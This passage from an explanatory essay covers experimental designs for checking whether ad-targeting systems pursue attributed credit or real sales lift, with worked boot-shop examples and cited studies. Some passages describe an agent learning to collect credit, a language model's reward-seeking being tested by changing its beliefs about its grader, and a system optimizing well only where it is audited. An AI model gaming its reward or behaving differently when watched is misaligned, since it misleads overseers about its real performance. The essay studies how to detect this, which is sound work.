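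The three-group test at Yahoo by Xu and colleagues used this design with only five advertisers. Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, compared two training targets across more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. Each campaign normally aimed its ads at people likely to buy. For a small share of its traffic, the researchers aimed the ads at people likely to click instead, and gave each version its own holdout. Most of these experiments were too small to be informative alone, so the researchers pooled them. The median cost of an incremental customer was $38.16 when the system aimed for purchases. Given the median loss in effectiveness from aiming for clicks, it would have been $49.93.

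This is strong evidence that what a system optimizes for changes the effect of its ads, although two of the four researchers worked at Meta, which sells the targeting. Neither version was trained on lift, so the experiment can't show how much better a system would do if it optimized for lift instead of purchases.

Haus' *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026) comes closer to answering that question, using experiments to compare campaigns that Meta's system optimised for predicted incremental conversions with campaigns it optimised for ordinary credited conversions. From July 2024 to June 2025, the incremental setting typically earned 0.80 times as much incremental revenue per dollar as the standard one, with an 80% interval from 0.58 to 1.10. Over the following year, the ratio was 1.26, with an interval from 1.11 to 1.43.

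The later result reverses the unfavourable one that Haus published in 2025, but the reason is unclear. More of the recent tests came from brands that sell only directly to consumers, where the ratio was 1.38, compared with 1.02 for brands that also sell through other channels. Some tests ran both settings at once with equal budgets. Others compared a holdout test of the incremental setting with the same brand's tests of the standard setting, so a change in season or product could explain part of the difference.

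### Withholding the action from a few cases

A second design makes comparisons within a single policy. The system scores each user and decides what to do as usual, but just before it acts, a random draw cancels the action in a small share of cases, say 5%. The system records the score, the probability of cancelling and whether it cancelled. The experimenter later groups users by score and compares purchases with and without the ad in each group.

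Suppose the boot shop's system scores users by how likely they are to buy if they see its ad, and shows the ad to everyone during the test.

| Users ranked by score | Buy with the ad | Buy without the ad | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 8.0% | 7.8% | 0.2 points |
| Third tenth | 4.0% | 3.4% | 0.6 points |
| Middle tenth | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0 point |
| Bottom tenth | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1 points |

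The scores correctly rank users by how likely they are to buy, and the ad has a positive effect in every row. But lift is five times as high in the middle tenth as in the top tenth. At $40 per sale, a bidder that relied on the scores would pay up to $3.20 to reach someone in the top tenth, where the ad is worth 8 cents, and up to 80 cents to reach someone in the middle tenth, where it is worth 40 cents.

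With a million users in each tenth, the 95% range for lift would be about −0.04 to 0.44 percentage points in the top tenth and 0.91 to 1.09 in the middle one. The range is wider at the top because purchases there vary more. If the shop withheld the ad from 50,000 people in each tenth, it would lose about 100 sales in the top tenth and 500 in the middle one.

Even if lift had risen steadily with the score, the system might have been pursuing purchases rather than lift, because likely buyers are sometimes also the easiest to persuade. A sharper check compares groups with the same lift but different baseline purchase rates. Suppose an ad raises purchases from 6.0% to 6.5% among regular customers and from 0.5% to 1.0% among newcomers. If each purchase is worth $40, the ad is worth 20 cents per person in both groups. A bidder that pursues lift will offer the same amount for each group, while one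 that pursues credited sales will offer up to $2.60 for a regular customer and 40 cents for a newcomer.

AdExchanger quotes Kory, of Haus, asking whether Meta's algorithm is so good at finding purchases that it reaches people who were going to buy anyway. A plot of lift against Meta's scores would help answer this, but advertisers can't see those scores. They can instead group people by their own records, such as time since last purchase, though this shows less about how the algorithm ranks people.

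The random assignment also has to last long enough. Chalasani and colleagues point out that the same user may appear in many auctions, so an ad shown in one can affect what she does after the next. If the system cancels Monday's ad but shows her another on Tuesday, the comparison measures the effect of showing her one fewer ad. To measure the whole campaign, the experimenter has to withhold all its ads from her throughout the test. This test also can't show what the system misses among people it never considers. To measure that, the system has to act on a random sample of the people it would normally reject.

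### Estimating the value of a policy that nobody has run

Random withholding also makes it possible to evaluate other policies from the same records. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, describe a method that gives each recorded case a weight according to how likely the new policy would have been to do the same thing:

estimated value = average of y × π(a | x) / e(a | x)

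Here y is the outcome, x is what the system knew about the user, and a is the action it took. The recorded probability of that action is e, and the new policy would have chosen it with probability π.

Take the top and middle tenths from the example, with a million users in each.

| | Purchases with the ad | Purchases without the ad |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 76,000 of 950,000 people | 3,900 of 50,000 people |
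| Middle tenth | 19,000 of 950,000 people | 500 of 50,000 people |

Suppose the shop can afford to advertise to only the top tenth or the middle tenth. The estimate for a policy that chooses the top tenth uses people in the top tenth who saw the ad and people in the middle tenth who didn't, which gives 76,000 / 0.95 + 500 / 0.05 = 90,000 sales. The estimate for a policy that chooses the middle tenth is 19,000 / 0.95 + 3,900 / 0.05 = 98,000. The difference of 8,000 has a standard error of about 1,300, mostly because each purchase without the ad counts 20 times.

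The method's result depends on which outcome y measures. If y counted only credited sales, the first policy would score 80,000 and the second 20,000, and the estimate would favour the wrong one. An experimenter can score each new version of a system on both credited sales and estimated total sales. If credited sales keep rising while estimated total sales fall, training is moving the system towards getting credit.

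Bottou and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, tested the method on Bing's search ads. An ad needs a minimum score to appear above the search results, and they multiplied that minimum by a random number, usually between about 0.5 and 1.7. From 22 million result pages, they estimated what would happen if the minimum were 18% lower. The results from a separate group of pages that had the lower minimum closely matched the estimates for clicks, revenue and the number of ads above the results. The randomisation caused a small increase in the number of ads and no significant change in clicks or revenue.

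The estimate becomes unreliable when the new policy often does something the old one rarely did, because a few cases then get very large weights. Bottou and colleagues drop those cases and calculate how far off the estimate could be as a result. If the remaining weights cover 98% of the new policy's behaviour, the true purchase rate could be up to 2 percentage points higher than the estimate. Many ads have a purchase rate lower than that, so an audit of rare purchases needs nearly complete coverage. Auditors can close the gap by randomising more widely, but not by collecting more data of the same kind.

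### Changing only the credit rule

The third design changes how the system earns credit and leaves everything else alone. An attribution rule has no influence on customers, so a change in the rule gives a policy that pursues sales no reason to behave differently. One version of the test is:

1. Make two copies of the same system, with the same ads, starting data and budget.
2. Credit the first copy only with sales within one day of an ad, and the second with sales within seven days.
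3. Assign users at random to the two copies and a group without ads, and let each copy retrain several times on its own group's results.
4. Compare whom each copy reaches and when, its credit under both rules, and all sales in its group.

Suppose the boot shop runs this test with four million users per group, and 40,000 people in the group without ads buy boots.

| | One-day credit | Seven-day credit |
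|---|---|---|
| Ads shown to people with boots in their basket | 60% | 25% |
| Sales within one day of an ad | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Sales within seven days of an ad | 11,000 | 14,000 |
| All sales | 42,000 | 42,100 |

Each copy has found the people who earn it the most credit, and the change barely affected total sales. If total sales had clearly risen under the seven-day rule, the longer window might have been a better guide to the ads' effect, for instance because customers take several days to decide.

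It is much easier to show that behaviour changed than that sales didn't. A few hundred ads would be enough to show that the copies target different people. But the difference of 100 sales has a 95% range from about −470 to 670, and the ads add only about 2,000 sales. Even with 12 million users, the test couldn't rule out that the seven-day rule increased the ads' effect by a third.

No published test appears to have carried out all these steps. Diemert and colleagues show that the same records can train bidders to behave in opposite ways, depending on which click gets credit for a sale. Ads shown soon after an earlier click had a high rate of credited sales when only the last click before a sale got credit, but a low rate when only the first click did. A bidder trained on the last-click labels would therefore bid more to reach people who had just clicked, while one trained on the first-click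 labels would bid less. But replaying old auctions can't show whether total sales would change, and the new bidder they tried on live traffic also used a different bidding formula.

Haus's tests measure what the ads caused, but Haus doesn't report whom the two settings reached. Meta's incremental setting also replaces ordinary credit with a prediction of the effect, so a policy that pursued sales could reasonably respond to the change.

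The same design would suit the helper agent described earlier, which decides whether to step in on other agents' tasks. One copy could be rewarded for every task that succeeds, and the other only for successful tasks it worked on. If the second copy steps in far more often and the success rate stays at 90%, it has learned to collect credit. Each copy would have to train under its own rule first, because a policy doesn't respond to a changed reward until it retrains. A language model might respond sooner if it knew about the change, which is why Højmark and colleagues could test for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader.

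A positive result shows that credit steers the policy in the situations tested, but not that the system has a concept of credit or would follow credit in a new market. For example, a bidder may only have learned that people with full baskets are worth a high bid.

### When each version reaches different people

Advertising platforms offer a tool, usually called an A/B test, for comparing two versions of a campaign. The platform randomly decides which version each user is eligible to see, but its targeting algorithm may then show the two versions to different kinds of people, as in the Louboutin example. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) calls this "divergent delivery".

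In a test of job ads for the city of Detroit on Facebook and Instagram, every ad had the same intended audience, but the ads reached different shares of women. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads for a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of those who saw ads for a patrol officer. The platform reports gender, so an analyst could correct for that difference, but not for the many other facts the algorithm uses.

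Divergent delivery can reverse a result. Braun and Schwartz imagine one ad based on words and another based on numbers, shown to poets and "quants". The table uses their figures, interpreted here as additional responses per 100 people.

| | Words ad | Numbers ad |
|---|---|---|
| Lift among poets | 12 | 8 |
| Lift among quants | 31 | 29 |
| Share of viewers who are quants | 42% | 74% |
| Lift among all viewers | 20 | 24 |

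The words ad works better on both kinds of people, but the numbers ad appears to win because the algorithm showed it mostly to quants, who respond more to either ad. A separate holdout for each ad gives the correct lift for that ad's own viewers, but comparing the two lifts still doesn't show which ad works better, because the two sets of viewers differ.

Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how common divergent delivery is by comparing user characteristics between groups. In 181,890 A/B tests, 22% of the differences were larger than 0.2 standard deviations, versus only 0.16% in 3,204 of Meta's lift tests, which compare one campaign with a holdout. Most of these researchers work for Meta, and they stress that divergent delivery is intentional, because advertisers want to know how an ad will perform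 with the targeting it will actually get.

That is a fair argument when the experiment is meant to compare policies, since a policy's choice of audience is part of what the experiment tests. The larger problem, as Burtch and colleagues explain, is that Meta's A/B tests have no group without ads and compare only attributed outcomes. An advertiser that used one to compare a credit-trained policy with an effect-trained one would pick whichever earned more credit. Comparing all purchases by everyone assigned to each policy avoids both problems, because random assignment makes those groups alike even if the people who see the ads differ.

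Isolating the effect of an ad's content is harder. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance when both versions had identical settings for goals, audience, budget, bidding and placement, but only three of the 181,890 tests met their strictest conditions. They found 17 more such tests over two years, and they don't claim that identical settings always prevent the imbalance.

### Shared budgets and auctions

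Versions can also interfere with each other if they share a budget or training data. Suppose two policies draw on one budget of $100,000. The credit-trained policy bids more, spends $80,000 and adds 1,600 sales, while the effect-trained policy spends the remaining $20,000 and adds 600. The credit-trained policy adds more sales in total, but the effect-trained policy adds more per $1,000 spent, 30 compared with 20. Neither comparison is fair, because the credit-trained policy had more money and the first dollars spent in a campaign usually add the most sales. Each policy needs a separate budget of equal size. Each also needs separate training data, because policies that retrain on pooled results will learn from each other's customers and become more alike.

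Auctions are harder to separate because each one involves several advertisers, and Bottou and colleagues think it is probably impossible to randomise users and advertisers at the same time. A small test also leaves market prices almost unchanged. If every advertiser stopped targeting likely buyers, the price of reaching those buyers would probably fall, and the gain from switching could be smaller or larger than the test found. Wernerfelt and colleagues give the same warning about their own experiment, which measures what happens when one advertiser changes its target and the others don't.

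Assigning whole regions keeps some of this interference out of the comparison, especially when ads affect people who didn't see them. But a country may have too few regions for an experiment to distinguish a 5% rise in sales from a 7% one. Checking what other experiments are running also helps. TikTok's system in *Attributed, But Not Incremental* excludes results when another experiment has interfered with the one it is using.

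### Effects that take time to appear

A policy that learns from credit may need several rounds of training before its behaviour changes much. In the earlier example of a budget that followed credited sales, a test that ended after the first week would have missed the whole decline in incremental sales.

The full effect on customers also takes time to appear. Suppose a credit-trained policy adds 2,000 sales in two weeks, but 1,500 of those customers would otherwise have bought a month later. An effect-trained policy adds 1,000 sales to people who would never have bought. The first policy looks twice as good after two weeks, but after two months it has added only half as many sales as the second.

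Wernerfelt and colleagues checked purchases again six months after their experiment and found that aiming for purchases had produced substantially more long-term customers per dollar than aiming for clicks. They caution that later retargeting may explain some of this. People who buy once are more likely to see further ads, so a long follow-up measures the combined effect of the first campaign and the later ads it led to.

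The Bing estimates are more limited, because Bottou and colleagues randomised individual page views and asked what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". A policy that fills the page with irrelevant ads might do well by that measure for weeks while users learn to ignore the ads or switch to another search engine.

### Keeping audits out of training

Once a system has trained on an experiment's results, its performance on that experiment is no longer an independent check. Using an experiment to choose between versions of a system causes the same problem, even if none of them trained on it. Suppose a company tests 20 versions that each raise sales by 5%, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 percentage point. The version with the best result will appear to raise sales by about 6.9% on average, and only a new experiment will show that it is no better than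 the rest.

TikTok judges each version of its model only on experiments that came after its training data. Those results can then help train the next version. This gives every version a fair test and wastes no data, as long as new experiments keep arriving.

A company that withholds actions at random can divide the withheld cases and their comparison cases in advance, using half to train an uplift model and half to audit the policy. It should split them by customer, because two records of the same customer are not independent. The team that trains the system shouldn't see the audit half until it has settled on a version, or it will gradually select versions that happen to do well on that half.

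The audit also has to cover the conditions in which the system normally works. If a company always runs its experiments in the same ten regions and rewards the system for the results, training can produce a policy that optimizes for lift in those regions and for credit everywhere else. Drawing new regions or users at random for each audit, and keeping the assignment out of the system's inputs, prevents the system from learning which cases are audited.
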